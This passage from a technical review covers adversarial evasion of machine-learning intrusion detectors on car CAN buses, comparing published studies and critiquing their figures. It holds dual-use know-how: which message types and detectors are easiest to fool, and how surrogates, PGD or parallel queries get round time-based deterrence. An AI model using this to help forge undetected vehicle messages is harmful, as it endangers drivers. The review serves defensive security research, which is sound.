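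In the 2023 study, "grey-box" meant nearly the reverse. The attacker knew the detector's design but had different training data. The results were again close to the black-box ones. Attackers therefore gained little from knowing only the design in this study or from having only the data in the other. Access to the trained model, with its learned parameters, did help them.

I put limited weight on the apparent benefit to a carmaker of keeping the model secret, because the detector would be in every car of the model line and an attacker can buy one of those cars. An attacker who had to train a surrogate on another car's traffic would probably do worse than the 10 points in the black-box test.

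### CANdito's resistance and its exceptions

The average of 31 points conceals large differences between detectors. In the white-box tests of Longari and colleagues, CANdito lost only about 5 points of recall, while the small autoencoder and the four predictors lost about 20 to 24. (These figures average over all three attack methods, including the weaker ones, so they are lower than the 31 points for the strongest method.)

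The predictor results don't support reading this as evidence that larger models resist evasion better, as some of the theory suggests. The long predictors have twice as many layers as the short ones, but in the 2024 results they were no harder to evade. Under one version of BIM, recall on gradual changes fell to 37% for the short LSTM predictor and 34% for the long one, and to 36% and 37% for the two GRU predictors. On injected replays, the long LSTM predictor was clearly the most vulnerable of the four.

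CANdito also differs from the predictors in giving a single verdict on each block of 40 messages, so an attacker has to hide all the forged messages in a block together. A predictor judges one message at a time, and Cerracchio and colleagues observed that it relies heavily on the most recent ones. CANdito's recall is therefore not directly comparable with a predictor's. A predictor that catches 37% of the messages in a 25-message attack still raises about nine alarms. However, the misses cluster. Cerracchio and colleagues found sequences in which every message got past a predictor, but too few such sequences against CANdito to study further.

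Rebuilding the input doesn't seem to help a detector resist evasion unless the network rebuilds a whole sequence. The small autoencoder lost about as much as the predictors did. In the 2024 study, its recall on gradual changes fell from 66% to 31%. In the 2023 tests, a plain network that compressed and rebuilt its input lost 32 of its 70 points on fuzzing, while CANnolo lost 4 of 98. These results fit the 2023 paper's claim, which credited LSTM autoencoders in particular, better than the broader 2025 conclusion by Longari and colleagues that autoencoders resist evasion better than predictors.

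#### Surrogates that did better than full knowledge

There is a further reason to doubt the 5-point figure. Cerracchio and colleagues took messages that they had altered to fool the long LSTM predictor and tried them on CANdito. These did more damage than messages altered against CANdito itself, in every attack except fuzzing:

| Attack | CANdito's recall, no evasion | Altered against CANdito itself | Altered against the LSTM predictor |
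| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replay | 66.2% | 57.3% | 56.8% |
| Injected replay | 72.7% | 65.8% | 55.9% |
| Gradual change to a random value | 92.0% | 88.4% | 85.4% |
| Gradual change to the minimum | 92.7% | 91.6% | 88.5% |
| Fuzzing | 100% | 98.4% | 99.0% |

They attribute this to CANdito's structure. An autoencoder is trained to reproduce its input, so each change to the input also changes the target, and the search alters all the forged messages in a window at once. As a result, the search converges very slowly and often fails. A predictor's target is a single message, which makes the search easier, and some of the altered messages it finds also evade CANdito.

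If that is right, the small white-box loss shows mainly that these search methods work badly on CANdito, not that evasive messages are rare or far away. An attacker who knows everything about a detector can do whatever an attacker with less knowledge can, so the true white-box loss can't be smaller than the loss from the best surrogate.

CANnolo, the older autoencoder, shows the same pattern more strongly in the 2023 tables. It detected 87% of replays before evasion. The attack with full knowledge lowered that rate by 6 percentage points, while an attack based on a small LSTM surrogate, trained on a separate recording, lowered it by 30.

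On the Car Hacking dataset, CANdito caught every forged gear reading when nobody tried to evade it. In one grey-box test, where the attacker never saw the model, its recall on the same attack fell from 1.0 to 0.14. Longari and colleagues write that no surrogate evaded CANdito, but their results table contains this figure. This is one attack in one dataset, and CANdito held up in most other tests, so its average loss of recall is small. A designer who chose it for that average would still have a detector that can miss 86% of forged gear readings.

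### Some messages are hard to forge quietly

How well evasion works also depends on which message the attacker wants to forge. The 2023 study sorted message types by how their contents behave and took one example of each. The table gives average recall over four attacks, before and after evasion with full knowledge of the detector, for CANnolo and a large GRU predictor:

| Content of the message | CANnolo | Large GRU predictor |
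| --- | --- | --- |
| All signals follow a strict pattern | 91% → 91% | 98% → 98% |
| At most ten different payloads occur | 80% → 80% | 81% → 80% |
| Sensor values that change smoothly | 97% → 63% | 97% → 49% |
| No clear pattern | 72% → 71% | 36% → 1% |

If a message can take only ten forms, or always follows the same pattern, changing even a few bits produces something the car would never send. Similarly, none of the evasion methods that Cerracchio and colleagues tried worked on one of their twelve message types, whose signals barely varied and depended closely on one another. An attacker has plenty of room with smoothly changing sensor values, because many values close to the expected one are equally plausible.

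One example per category is weak evidence, but the explanation is convincing. It also raises a safety concern, because the messages that are easiest to forge undetected carry physical measurements, which other control units are likely to act on.

The 2023 study measured the attacker's changes by counting flipped bits. It reported that hiding a message took one to three flips on average, but generally more than five for smoothly changing sensor values. The count is a poor guide to the effect on the car, because flipping one bit of an eight-bit number can change its value by anything from 1, for the lowest bit, to 128, for the highest. Longari and colleagues assumed that a few flipped bits barely change what an attack does, but conceded that this doesn't always hold. The later studies instead measured the change in each signal's value.

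### Changes that made attacks easier to detect

The other detectors sometimes had higher recall on messages that Cerracchio and colleagues had altered to fool CANdito than on the unaltered attack. The 2023 study has similar cases. With a large GRU network as the surrogate, for example, a small GRU detector caught 7 percentage points more of the replayed messages after they were altered.

Part of the reason is that two detectors can model normal traffic differently. The search moves a message closer to the surrogate's model, which may move it further from the real detector's. Replays are especially easy to spoil because they are genuine traffic, with values that follow on correctly from one another, and altering some of the messages can break that continuity. The predictors are highly sensitive to a single jump in values. In one example from the 2024 study, a few messages that the search had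 failed to hide disrupted the predictor's classification of the rest of the sequence.

This can't be the whole explanation, because recall sometimes rose in the 2025 results even though the average change to the messages rounds to zero. Changes that small can hardly have made the attack more conspicuous. The cause of those rises is unclear, which is a reason not to read much into differences of a few points in either direction.

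### Successful evasion often undoes the attack

For gradual-change attacks on the short LSTM predictor, the three methods of Cerracchio and colleagues gave quite different bargains. They measured the changes as the 2025 study did, by the average largest change to any one signal, where 1 is the signal's full range:

| Evasion method | Recall | Average largest change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 81% | – |
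| BIM with shrinking steps | 57% | 0.05 |
| BIM with steps of fixed length | 37% | 0.19 |
| DeepFool | 31% | 0.48 |

DeepFool got the most messages past the detectors, but it changed a signal by nearly half of its range on average. The changes to the altered messages were larger than these averages, which also include messages that had already passed and needed no change.

When Cerracchio and colleagues plotted the altered signals, they found that changes above about 0.15 often brought the forged signal very close to the value the silenced control unit would have sent. The detector raised no alarm, and they described the attack as "almost identical to not carrying out any attack".

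This happens because a predictor scores each message by comparing it with a forecast. If the predictor is accurate, the forecast is close to the genuine value, so an attacker who lowers the score also moves the forged value back towards the genuine one. Stronger methods move it back further. Attacks that change a signal gradually are weakened most, because they consist only of that one signal drifting away from its normal course.

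A forged message keeps its "malicious" label even if the changes have made it harmless, so each one that passes the detector lowers recall and counts as a success for the attacker. The 31-point white-box loss in the 2025 study is therefore an upper estimate of the damage from that method. For a forger who wants the car to do something, the method in the table that alters messages least is probably the better guide. It changed the signal by about a twentieth of its range and cut recall from 81% to 57%, which is still a serious loss. The researchers judged whether messages would keep their effect by looking at example plots, so it is unknown how many would have.

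CANdito shows the same trade-off but starts with higher recall. On gradual changes, both versions of BIM lowered its recall from 92% to 91% with changes of 0.01 or less. DeepFool lowered it to 88%, but with a larger average change of 0.15.

### Time, and the missing car

The search needs many trial runs on the copied detector and may finish too late, so both the 2024 and the 2025 study tested whether an attacker could prepare altered sequences in advance and send them later. This worked reliably for 2 of the 12 message types. For the other 10, the later traffic rarely matched closely enough. The manufacturer keeps the meaning of its messages secret, so it is unknown what the two vulnerable types control in the car or how dangerous the weakness is.

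Because of the same secrecy, the researchers had to infer the signals and may have got some wrong. A change that looks small in an inferred signal could have a large effect on the control unit that reads it, or no effect at all.

The main limitation, which the researchers state, is that they had no test vehicle. They edited recordings, which can't react to the changes. In a moving car, a forged speed reading could make other control units brake, shift gear or switch on a warning light, which would change their messages and so the traffic the detector sees next. This might expose an attack that went undetected in the recording, since the genuine signals would start to behave oddly. It might also help the attacker, if the car's real speed moved to match the forged one. A recording also can't show whether an altered message would still have affected the car.

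The three studies measure only detectors trained on ordinary traffic and not hardened against an attacker who adapts. Cerracchio and colleagues mention adversarial training as the obvious remedy, but none of the studies tests it.

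## Decision trees and a neural network tested on the ROAD dataset

Hossain and Moriano tested supervised classifiers, which were trained on labelled examples of every attack they later had to detect, whereas the Milan detectors were trained only on normal traffic. They compared a small neural network with four models built from decision trees, using about 1.55 million messages, 3.2% of them malicious. The attacker could change only the payload bytes.

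### The ROAD recordings

The messages come from ROAD, which Verma, Bridges and colleagues (2024), in *A comprehensive guide to CAN IDS data*, recorded at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. It contains about three hours of attack-free traffic and 30 minutes of attacks, all from one car whose make the laboratory keeps secret. During the attacks the car ran on a dynamometer, a test stand with rollers, so the researchers could check what each attack did to it. Hossain and Moriano used six attacks:

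| Attack | Effect on the car | Malicious messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fuzzing | Many, including a dead accelerator pedal and moving seats | 1,061 |
| False wheel speeds | Accelerator stops working | 5,493 |
| Speedometer at maximum | False speed on the dashboard | 17,221 |
| Coolant temperature at maximum | Warning light | 88 |
| Reverse light on | Light shines while the car is in drive | 15,195 |
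| Reverse light off | Light stays dark while the car is in reverse | 10,605 |

ROAD is a harder test than the more widely used Car Hacking dataset, whose attacks flood the bus with forged messages. Verma and colleagues also found that someone was driving the car in Car Hacking's attack-free recording but not during the attacks.

Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Driven Intrusion Detection Systems (IDS) on the ROAD Dataset*, ran the same tree-based models on both datasets. The models scored perfectly on Car Hacking but poorly on ROAD, where the best averaged about 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of that drop comes from the task, because these models had to name the attack, whereas Hossain and Moriano asked only whether a message was malicious. ROAD contains each targeted attack twice, once with the genuine messages left in and once with them deleted to imitate a masquerade. The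 forged messages are the same in both versions, so a model that classifies one message at a time can't tell the two attacks apart.

### Baselines and the Matthews coefficient

Because plain accuracy means little when malicious messages are so rare, Hossain and Moriano report the Matthews correlation coefficient, which uses all four cells of the count table:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

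$TP$ is the number of attacks caught, $FN$ the number of attacks missed, $FP$ the number of false alarms and $TN$ the number of harmless messages passed. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect detector, 0 for one no better than chance and −1 for one that is always wrong. The hypothetical detector in the first section's table of counts is 98.7% accurate but has a coefficient of only 0.81.

The four tree-based models are a single decision tree, a random forest, extra trees and XGBoost. A random forest averages many trees, each grown on a random sample of the data. Extra trees also picks the thresholds inside each tree at random. XGBoost adds trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. All four scored about 0.91, catching 89% of attacks and flagging 0.2% of harmless messages. The neural network, which has four layers of 16 units and fewer than 1,000 adjustable parameters,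 scored 0.85. It caught 75% of attacks but raised fewer than half as many false alarms. The comparison does not hold the false-alarm rate fixed, so a lower alarm threshold might have closed some of that gap.

These baselines are probably too favourable. Hossain and Moriano shuffled all the messages and set 30% aside for testing. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of data from industrial control systems, warns that this kind of split puts near-duplicates in both the training and test sets and inflates scores. The decision tree's results are consistent with this. It missed 11.2% of malicious messages in the test set and 11.0% in the whole dataset, most of which it had trained on. A classifier usually does noticeably better on its training data unless the test data largely repeat it.

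### The reverse-light-on attack

Hossain and Moriano computed the altered messages on the neural network, with full knowledge of it, and then gave the same messages to the tree models. They used FGSM, BIM and PGD with two limits on the change. The larger limit let each byte move by about 2% of its range, and the smaller one by a fifth of that. For the attack that switches the reverse light on, the detectors missed these shares of the malicious messages:

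| Detector | Unaltered | FGSM or BIM | PGD, smaller changes | PGD, larger changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision tree | 2% | 2% | 59% | 95% |
| Random forest | 2% | 2% | 39% | 93% |
| XGBoost | 2% | 2% | 53% | 93% |
| Extra trees | 2% | 2% | 15% | 50% |
| Neural network | 11% | 11% | 21% | 46% |

Changing the malicious messages by 2% cut detection by three of the tree models from nearly all of them to almost none. Extra trees kept half its recall, and the neural network, initially the weakest detector, ended up slightly ahead of it. These counts cover all 15,195 malicious messages in the scenario, which is more than the test set contains, so the detectors also missed slightly altered copies of messages they had trained on.

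### Attacks the detectors had already missed

The paper's headline measure is the attack success rate, the share of altered malicious messages that the detector passes:

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{FN_{\text{altered}}}{TP_{\text{altered}} + FN_{\text{altered}}}$$

This rate includes messages that the detector would have missed anyway. That makes little difference in the reverse-light-on scenario, where the tree models had missed only 2% before any change, but it makes a large difference elsewhere. The next table compares the rate under PGD with the larger changes to the share missed before any change. The number of altered messages is calculated from the published counts and rates.

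| Scenario | Altered messages | Tree models, before → after | Network, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fuzzing | about 630 | 0% → 0–51% | 2% → 4% |
| Speedometer | about 14,800 | 3% → 19–53% | 25% → 21% |
| Coolant | 6 | 30% → 67–83% | 100% → 100% |
| Reverse light off | about 6,400 | 43–44% → 95–99.7% | 63% → 86% |
| Reverse light on | 15,195 | 2% → 50–95% | 11% → 46% |

In the coolant scenario, the network missed all 88 unaltered messages, so altering messages could not lower its detection rate further. Hossain and Moriano describe the attack's 100% success rate against the network as a complete failure to detect altered messages. That rate comes from six altered messages, so each one accounts for about 17 percentage points.

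The reverse-light-off attack evaded the tree models 43% of the time without any alteration, and it accounts for 84% of the single decision tree's misses. With FGSM or BIM applied, the evasion rate was 44%, so these methods added almost nothing. *Evaluating lightweight unsupervised online IDS for masquerade attacks in CAN* (2024) also ranks this attack as the hardest to detect of ROAD's five targeted attacks. Verma and colleagues explain that it changes a single bit, which is hard to notice without looking at other signals. The same message also carries the speedometer reading. The detectors caught the reverse-light-on attack much more often, possibly because a lit reverse light is unusual at high speed, while an unlit one is ordinary at low speed.

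The labels may also be at fault. Guerra and colleagues labelled the same recordings and counted 5,480 malicious messages for reverse light off and 8,034 for reverse light on, a little over half of Hossain and Moriano's figures. For coolant, they counted 43 to Hossain and Moriano's 88. Verma and colleagues had sent one forged message after each genuine one, so a count nearly twice as high could mean that some genuine messages were also labelled malicious. If so, some of the "missed attacks" were genuine messages. Neither paper gives enough detail to settle this.

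Among the tree models, extra trees had the lowest evasion success rates on the fuzzing, speedometer and reverse-light-on attacks. But its rate was 67% for coolant and 99.7% for reverse light off, so it lost this advantage on the attack that was already hardest to detect without evasion. Both rates are above the "generally below 0.6" that Hossain and Moriano report for every scenario in concluding that extra trees resists evasion best.

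The wheel-speed attack has no evasion result because none of its altered versions passed the researchers' validity checks. The absence of missed attacks therefore doesn't show that the detectors resist evasion. The published Matthews coefficients for altered messages are hard to use because they don't match the counts beside them. Under FGSM, the decision tree missed 273 reverse-light-on attacks and raised 2,025 false alarms. These counts give a coefficient of about 0.93, but the table lists 0.12.

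### Why the trees did worse than the network

The changes that Hossain and Moriano computed against the neural network often degraded the tree models' detection more than the network's, although attacks usually weaken when transferred to another model. In the speedometer scenario, the network's miss rate stayed at 21% under every method, while PGD with the larger changes got about half of the altered messages past three of the tree models. Because the changes gained nothing against the network, a decision boundary shared with it is very unlikely to explain their success against the trees.

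BIM's results are just as odd. It differs from PGD mainly in lacking a random starting point, yet it had almost no effect, even when the attacker knew every parameter of the network. This may be because the network was so confident about most messages that its gradient was practically zero. With almost no gradient to follow, FGSM and BIM would have left the bytes nearly unchanged, while PGD's random start would still have altered them. In that case, much of the damage to the tree models came from random noise. Hossain and Moriano did not test this by trying random changes of the same size.

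It would make the result worse for the tree models, because evading them would then take no knowledge of any detector. It is also plausible from the way trees work. A tree can isolate a forged payload that recurs in its training data by placing thresholds close to the exact byte values, and a tiny change then carries the message across one of them. In a random forest many trees share similar thresholds and fail together. Extra trees scatters its thresholds, so a small change crosses fewer of them. (A later section covers Maverick, a monitor for tree ensembles.)

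The five detectors each assess one message at a time, whereas CANdito, which resisted most of the evasion attempts by Longari and colleagues, assesses 40 together.

### Whether an altered message is still an attack

Hossain and Moriano do not rule out that an altered message loses its meaning, and this risk differs between scenarios. A speedometer signal at its maximum still shows an absurd speed after a 2% change. The reverse light depends on one bit, and a small change to its byte can flip that bit back and undo the attack. The researchers did not check whether this happened, which depends on the bit's position in the byte. The changes also affect the message's other bytes, which may hold unrelated signals or counters that the receiving control unit checks.

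The speedometer scenario is therefore better evidence of a real weakness than the more dramatic reverse-light figures. In that scenario, the share of attacks missed rose from 3% to between 45% and 53% for three tree models, and to 19% for extra trees.

### A surrogate trained on other data

An attacker rarely has full knowledge of the detector. In *Adversarial Attacks on Intrusion Detection Systems in In-Vehicle Networks*, Aloraini, Javed and Rana (2024) assumed an attacker who can record normal traffic from a car's diagnostic port but cannot see the detector or its training data. The attacker adds flood messages, which are easy to imitate, to the normal traffic and trains a surrogate network on the mixture.

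The two targets were a small neural network and MTH-IDS, a published detector that combines tree-based classifiers with a search for unknown attacks. Both were trained on the attack recordings of the Car Hacking dataset. The surrogate used the dataset's separate attack-free recording, but its flood messages came from the same file as the targets'. The attacker was therefore somewhat better informed than the scenario implies.

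The table gives the results for FGSM with the largest changes tested, about 4% of a byte's range. The F1 score combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct.

| Detector | Flood messages missed | Harmless messages flagged | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network, unaltered | 0% | 15% | 95% |
| Network, altered | 100% | 31% | 38% |
| MTH-IDS, unaltered | 0% | 23% | 88% |
| MTH-IDS, altered | 0% | 75% | 79% |

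According to the abstract, the score of MTH-IDS fell from 97% to 79%, but the 97% comes from different test data. On the messages that the researchers altered, the score fell from 88% to 79%.

The network's F1 score was 99% on shuffled test data, but on unaltered traffic from a separate recording of the same car it flagged 15% of harmless messages, and MTH-IDS flagged 23%. Aloraini and colleagues attribute these false alarms partly to the resemblance between fuzzing and normal traffic. The observation by Verma and colleagues suggests another reason, that the detectors were trained on traffic recorded while nobody was driving the car and then tested on traffic recorded on the road. Hossain and Moriano's detectors have not been tested on a separate recording. *AI-Enabled Hardware-in-the-Loop Validation for Automotive Cybersecurity*, a review of testing methods, also cautions that high detection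 on one dataset may not carry over to another vehicle.

The network's total failure on flood messages is less serious than it looks. In every test it missed either all 587,521 messages or none, as one would expect if the flood repeated a single message. The attack keeps its full effect because a flood works through its priority and volume, whatever the payload contains, but a simple timing-based detector would catch it by that volume. MTH-IDS missed no flood messages because its trees recognise a flood mainly by the identifier, which the attacker was not allowed to change.

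### Induced false alarms

An attacker who alters harmless messages until they set off alarms might wear down drivers' trust or make the car react to an attack that isn't happening. In Hossain and Moriano's tests on ROAD, this worked on fewer than 2% of altered messages for every detector and method. The highest rate was 1.8%, for the neural network in the coolant scenario, where it had previously raised no false alarms. That is still about one false alarm per 55 altered messages, which would be enough to disturb a car that responded to single alarms.

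Aloraini and Javed (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks in Intrusion Detection Systems*, had found far higher rates with the same five kinds of model, trained on Car Hacking and attacked with full knowledge. With changes of up to 2% of a byte's range, the highest success rates were:

| Detector | Car Hacking | ROAD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision tree | 89% | 1.4% |
| Extra trees | 75% | under 1% |
| Random forest | 66% | under 1% |
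| XGBoost | 49% | 1.0% |
| Neural network | 39% | 1.8% |

The figures for the decision tree and extra trees come from a method designed for trees, which Hossain and Moriano did not use. But FGSM alone reached 39% to 68% on Car Hacking, so that tree method explains only a small part of the difference.

The attack examples in the training data probably explain more. Fuzzing messages in Car Hacking contain random values, so a detector trained on them learns to treat unfamiliar payloads as malicious, including those of slightly altered harmless messages. Aloraini and Javed report that their detectors mostly mistook such altered messages for spoofing or fuzzing. In ROAD, every fuzzing message has the same maximum payload, one other attack falsifies the four wheel speeds, and each of the rest falsifies a single signal. A detector trained on ROAD can learn those few patterns and pass everything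 else, so it raises few false alarms on altered harmless messages but also misses slightly altered forged ones.

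## Attack time as a measure of effort

Hossain and Moriano evaded tree-based detectors indirectly, using changes they had computed on a neural network. An attacker can also attack the trees directly, by submitting altered messages and watching how the detector responds. This takes time because it requires many submissions, and Barletta, Caivano and colleagues (2025), at the University of Bari and IMT Lucca, proposed using the delay as a defence. *Leveraging Trustworthy AI for Automotive Security in Multi-Domain Operations* estimates how long one such attack would take against three tree ensembles as the number of trees grows. In image research, *Test-time Adversarial Defense with Opposite Adversarial Path and High Attack Time Cost* (2024) also counts a long attack time as a merit of a defence.

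### The estimates

The attack, Zeroth Order Optimization (ZOO), was designed for image classifiers. Without gradients, an attacker can't calculate which way to move an input, so ZOO makes small changes, queries the detector after each one and compares the outputs. A tree ensemble runs every query through all of its trees, so each query takes longer when the ensemble has more trees.

Barletta and colleagues trained a random forest, a gradient boosting model and XGBoost on three-fifths of 461,350 messages from OTIDS, a public set of CAN recordings. Gradient boosting is the general method behind XGBoost, and both add trees in rounds. They then estimated how long a desktop computer with a six-core processor would need to alter another fifth of the messages, 92,270 in all. The estimate was about 31 hours for a random forest of 81 trees. With 80 rounds, it was about 2 hours for gradient boosting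 and 9 hours for XGBoost.

For the forest, that is 111,600 seconds divided by 92,270 messages, or about 1.2 seconds per message.

Barletta and colleagues conclude that the number of trees can serve as a built-in deterrent in random forests and gradient boosting, but not in XGBoost. They fitted a straight line to each model's estimates, and those lines give the following times, which differ slightly from the rounded ones above:

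| Detector | 20 trees or rounds | 80 trees or rounds | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random forest | 9.4 hours | 30.1 hours | 221% |
| Gradient boosting | 2.0 hours | 2.4 hours | 21% |
| XGBoost | 8.9 hours | 9.5 hours | 6% |

Only the forest gains much from extra trees. Increasing gradient boosting from 20 to 80 rounds delays the attacker by about 25 minutes over the whole set of messages. The group rejected XGBoost because its estimates did not follow the line consistently. This is odd, since each extra round adds 33 seconds to the attack on XGBoost and only 25 to the attack on gradient boosting, and XGBoost with 20 rounds would delay this attacker more than three times as long as gradient boosting with 80.

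Each extra tree in the forest adds about 21 minutes to the attack, fifty times as much as a round of gradient boosting. Forests usually have deeper trees than gradient boosting does, but depth alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large, because even a deep tree needs only a few dozen comparisons to classify a message. Much of the difference probably comes from how the software calls each tree. If so, an attacker could avoid much of the delay by running the same forest in faster code, without changing how the detector classifies messages.

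The estimates are also rough. The group took each one after about five minutes of computing, by which time the attack on the 81-tree forest would have altered around 250 messages, or 0.3% of the total. An average over 250 messages is reasonable if they are typical of the rest, but the study gives no margin of error. The group also tested only one configuration of the attack and left others to future work.

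Two related papers add no independent support. *Towards the Responsible/Trustworthy AI in Multi-Domain Operations for Cyber Social Security* (Barletta, Caivano and colleagues, 2025) had already presented the same three fitted lines, and *Cybersecurity Education in Multi-Domain Operations* (Caivano, Catalano and colleagues, 2025) repeats the conclusion without new timings.

### Retraining while the attacker computes

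The case for deterrence also depends on how fast the defender can respond. Barletta and colleagues timed adversarial training of the forest and gradient boosting on a set that included the 92,270 altered messages. The longest runs took about 150 seconds for the forest, with 105 trees, and about 670 seconds for gradient boosting, with 105 rounds. They didn't time XGBoost because they had already ruled it out.

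At 81 trees, the forest's fitted retraining time is about 100 seconds, roughly a thousandth of the attack time. For gradient boosting at 80 rounds, it is about a sixteenth of the attack time. The group recommends the forest because it would give a security team that notices an intrusion the most time to retrain the detector while the attacker is still computing.

But the attacker doesn't have to alter all 92,270 messages before using the first. The sequences that Cerracchio and colleagues forged were 25 messages long. At 1.2 seconds per message, 25 would be ready in 30 seconds, well before the retraining was done. Against gradient boosting, they would be ready in less than three seconds.

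The retraining times also leave out most of the defender's work. The defender has to produce the altered messages before the detector can learn from them, and with the same method and computer as the attacker, this also takes 31 hours. Adding trees lengthens this step equally for both sides. A carmaker can do the work before the car goes on sale, or use fewer altered messages, but then comparing 31 hours with 100 seconds no longer shows which side can act faster.

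Barletta and colleagues left to future work the question of how long an attacker would need against the retrained detector. They also didn't measure how the attack's success rate changed with the number of trees, relying on an earlier study of the same models in their default form. A larger forest could therefore take longer to attack but be just as easy to evade. They rate the benefit for prevention below that for detection and response, because deterrence "does not categorically prevent the execution of the attack".

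Adding trees also slows the detector. The attacker makes many queries per altered message, but only for the messages that need altering, while the detector has to run every message on the bus through the same trees for as long as the car is in use. The section on in-car computing discusses how many trees a control unit can run.

### Ways around the delay

The search treats each message separately, so an attacker with a copy of the detector can divide the messages among many processors. On 128 cores of similar speed, the 31-hour search would take about 15 minutes if it originally used one of the desktop's cores, or about an hour and a half if it used all six.

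Whether the attacker has a copy of the detector depends on how they got in. In Barletta and colleagues' scenario, the attacker takes over one control unit and then either breaks into the detector or takes over a module that receives its outputs. An attacker who breaks into the detector might be able to copy it, or switch it off, which would make evasion unnecessary. An attacker who sees only the outputs has to send every query through the car's own detector. The delay would matter most in this second case, but the times from a desktop computer don't apply, because the speed of the control unit and the bus would determine how long the queries take.

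An attacker can also avoid querying the forest during the search by working on a surrogate, as Hossain and Moriano did with their small neural network. The size of the forest then has no effect on how long the search takes. In most of the attacks on CANdito, too, using a simpler surrogate did more damage than the slow direct search.

### Similar damage in very different times

The timing work relies on an earlier study, *Black-Box Adversarial ML Attacks on IDS and Multi-Domain Impact Analysis* (Barletta, Caivano and Catalano, 2024). That study used ZOO against a single decision tree and the same three ensembles, again on OTIDS, and reduced their weighted accuracy by about 70%. It also tried an inference attack, which aims to extract information from a model rather than evade it, but this failed.

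The 70% figure shows that these detectors are fragile, but it measures accuracy rather than recall. In the timing study, the altered set is the same size as the fifth of the data it came from, so it includes harmless messages as well as malicious ones. If the 2024 study did the same, its figure mixes missed attacks with false alarms. A forger gains only from missed attacks, which can't be counted from accuracy alone.

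The timing study also doesn't mention checking that its altered messages were still valid, so it is unclear how many of them a control unit could send. Cerracchio (2023), in the summary of a thesis on CAN detectors, warns that most evasion methods were built for image pixels and need extra work on data with stricter rules, such as CAN payloads. An attack that had to follow such rules could take more queries per message, so 1.2 seconds may underestimate the time needed to forge a working message.

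*Adversarial Manipulation of CAN Bus IDS* (Barletta, Caivano and colleagues, 2026), the group's newest study, tested two attacks that need only the detector's final verdict, not a score showing how close a message came to passing. This makes them more plausible for an attacker who can see only alarms. The Boundary attack starts from a heavily changed input that already evades the classifier, then reduces the change step by step while keeping the wrong verdict. According to *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025), critics point out that its random walk along the decision boundary needs many queries. The other attack, HopSkipJump, was a later attempt to use fewer.

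Each attack reduced weighted accuracy by about 70%, the same as ZOO, but Barletta and colleagues describe the attack times as "profoundly different" and judge the Boundary attack the better fit for CAN data. Research on images would suggest the opposite. The result also weakens the case for deterrence, because a designer who sets the number of trees to slow one attack can't be sure it will slow another. The 2026 study still finds that the number of trees affects attack time in some ensembles, and it again favors the random forest after retraining.

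Attack times on other networks show a similar spread. *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* (2026), a study of black-box evasion in networks of connected devices, reports an average of 0.11 seconds per altered example of flood traffic against a random forest, about a tenth of the 1.2 seconds on CAN data. On a second dataset, the averages ranged from 0.01 seconds against a decision tree to 1.65 seconds against a nearest-neighbour classifier. These times exclude training, which the attacker completes once beforehand, and the data and hardware differ from Barletta's, so the comparison supports only the loose conclusion that 1.2 seconds is not a lower limit for evading a random forest.

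Attack time also doesn't measure how much an attack is weakened to avoid detection. *FlowerSec* (2026) ran HopSkipJump against a detector for wireless sensor networks and evaded it with 80 of 100 malicious samples. Seventy of the 80 came from attacks in which a compromised node drops traffic it should forward. None came from flooding, because a flood needs the high traffic volume that exposes it. Even the successful samples required large changes to the node's behaviour, which weakened the attack. An attacker forging speed messages on a CAN bus faces the same problem when the search moves the false speed closer to the true one.

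### When the attacker knows the model

Meyers, Löfstedt and Elmroth (2024), in *Massively Parallel Evasion Attacks and the Pitfalls of Adversarial Retraining*, also measured computing time, but for an attacker who knows the model and its gradients. They attacked support vector machines, classifiers that place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. They chose these models because they take little computation to run, which gives a low estimate of the computation larger models would need. The data, none of which came from cars, consisted of artificial clusters that a flat boundary can separate, one collection of network intrusions and one of social media accounts.

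The researchers ran many PGD configurations in parallel, one per core on a 128-core processor, and limited the change to one standard deviation per feature. Attack time had a correlation of only 0.18 with the resulting error, so it accounted for about 3% of the variation in error. The size of the permitted change (0.34) and the length of each step (0.54) were more strongly correlated with error. More computing did little to improve a badly chosen attack, while a well-chosen one worked quickly.

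This relationship differs from the one in the Bari experiment, where the attack stayed the same and the model grew. Both relationships affect how to read a figure such as 31 hours, which is the time that one configuration of one method took. An attacker who can test many configurations will keep the fastest one that works.

Meyers and colleagues also argue that defending takes more time than attacking. The time to attack grows in proportion to the number of messages altered, and the attacker may need to alter only a few. The time to train a support vector machine grows at least with the square of the number of training examples, so doubling the data at least quadruples the training time. Retraining on altered examples also requires time to produce them, which Barletta's 100 seconds does not include. After up to 20 rounds of retraining, finding a strong attack still took only milliseconds.

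Retraining also raised the average error on unaltered data from 0.02% to roughly 50%, which is no better than guessing for a detector with two possible answers. This increase should be treated with some caution, because plots in the same paper show accuracy on unaltered data no higher than about 75% even before retraining, which is hard to reconcile with an error of 0.02%, and because the simplest of the three types of model kept its accuracy. The paper is also inconsistent about computing time, which grows exponentially with retraining according to the abstract but linearly according to the results section.

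The two groups reach opposite conclusions about whether the attacker or the defender needs more time, mostly because they assume attackers with different knowledge. Trees also train much faster than support vector machines on large datasets, which favours Barletta's defender. But neither group's timings account for a black-box attacker's risk of being noticed. Meyers and colleagues point out that every query adds to this risk, so an attacker who has to query the car's own detector has reason to keep the number of queries low, regardless of computing time. The Bari timing study reports seconds, not queries, so it can't show how exposed such an attacker would be.

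## Adversarial training of CAN detectors

To harden a CAN detector through adversarial training, the defender alters malicious messages from the training data until the detector classifies them as benign, then adds the altered copies to the training data with the label "malicious". The defender then retrains the detector and tests it on unaltered traffic, to see whether it still catches ordinary attacks without more false alarms, and on altered messages, to see whether evasion has become harder.

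Tests on altered messages can easily be too weak. Retraining moves the decision boundary, so messages that fooled the old detector may fail against the new one while slightly different ones succeed. An attacker can search for these, so a fair test computes new altered messages against the retrained detector and includes kinds of change that the training left out.

### First results on car traffic

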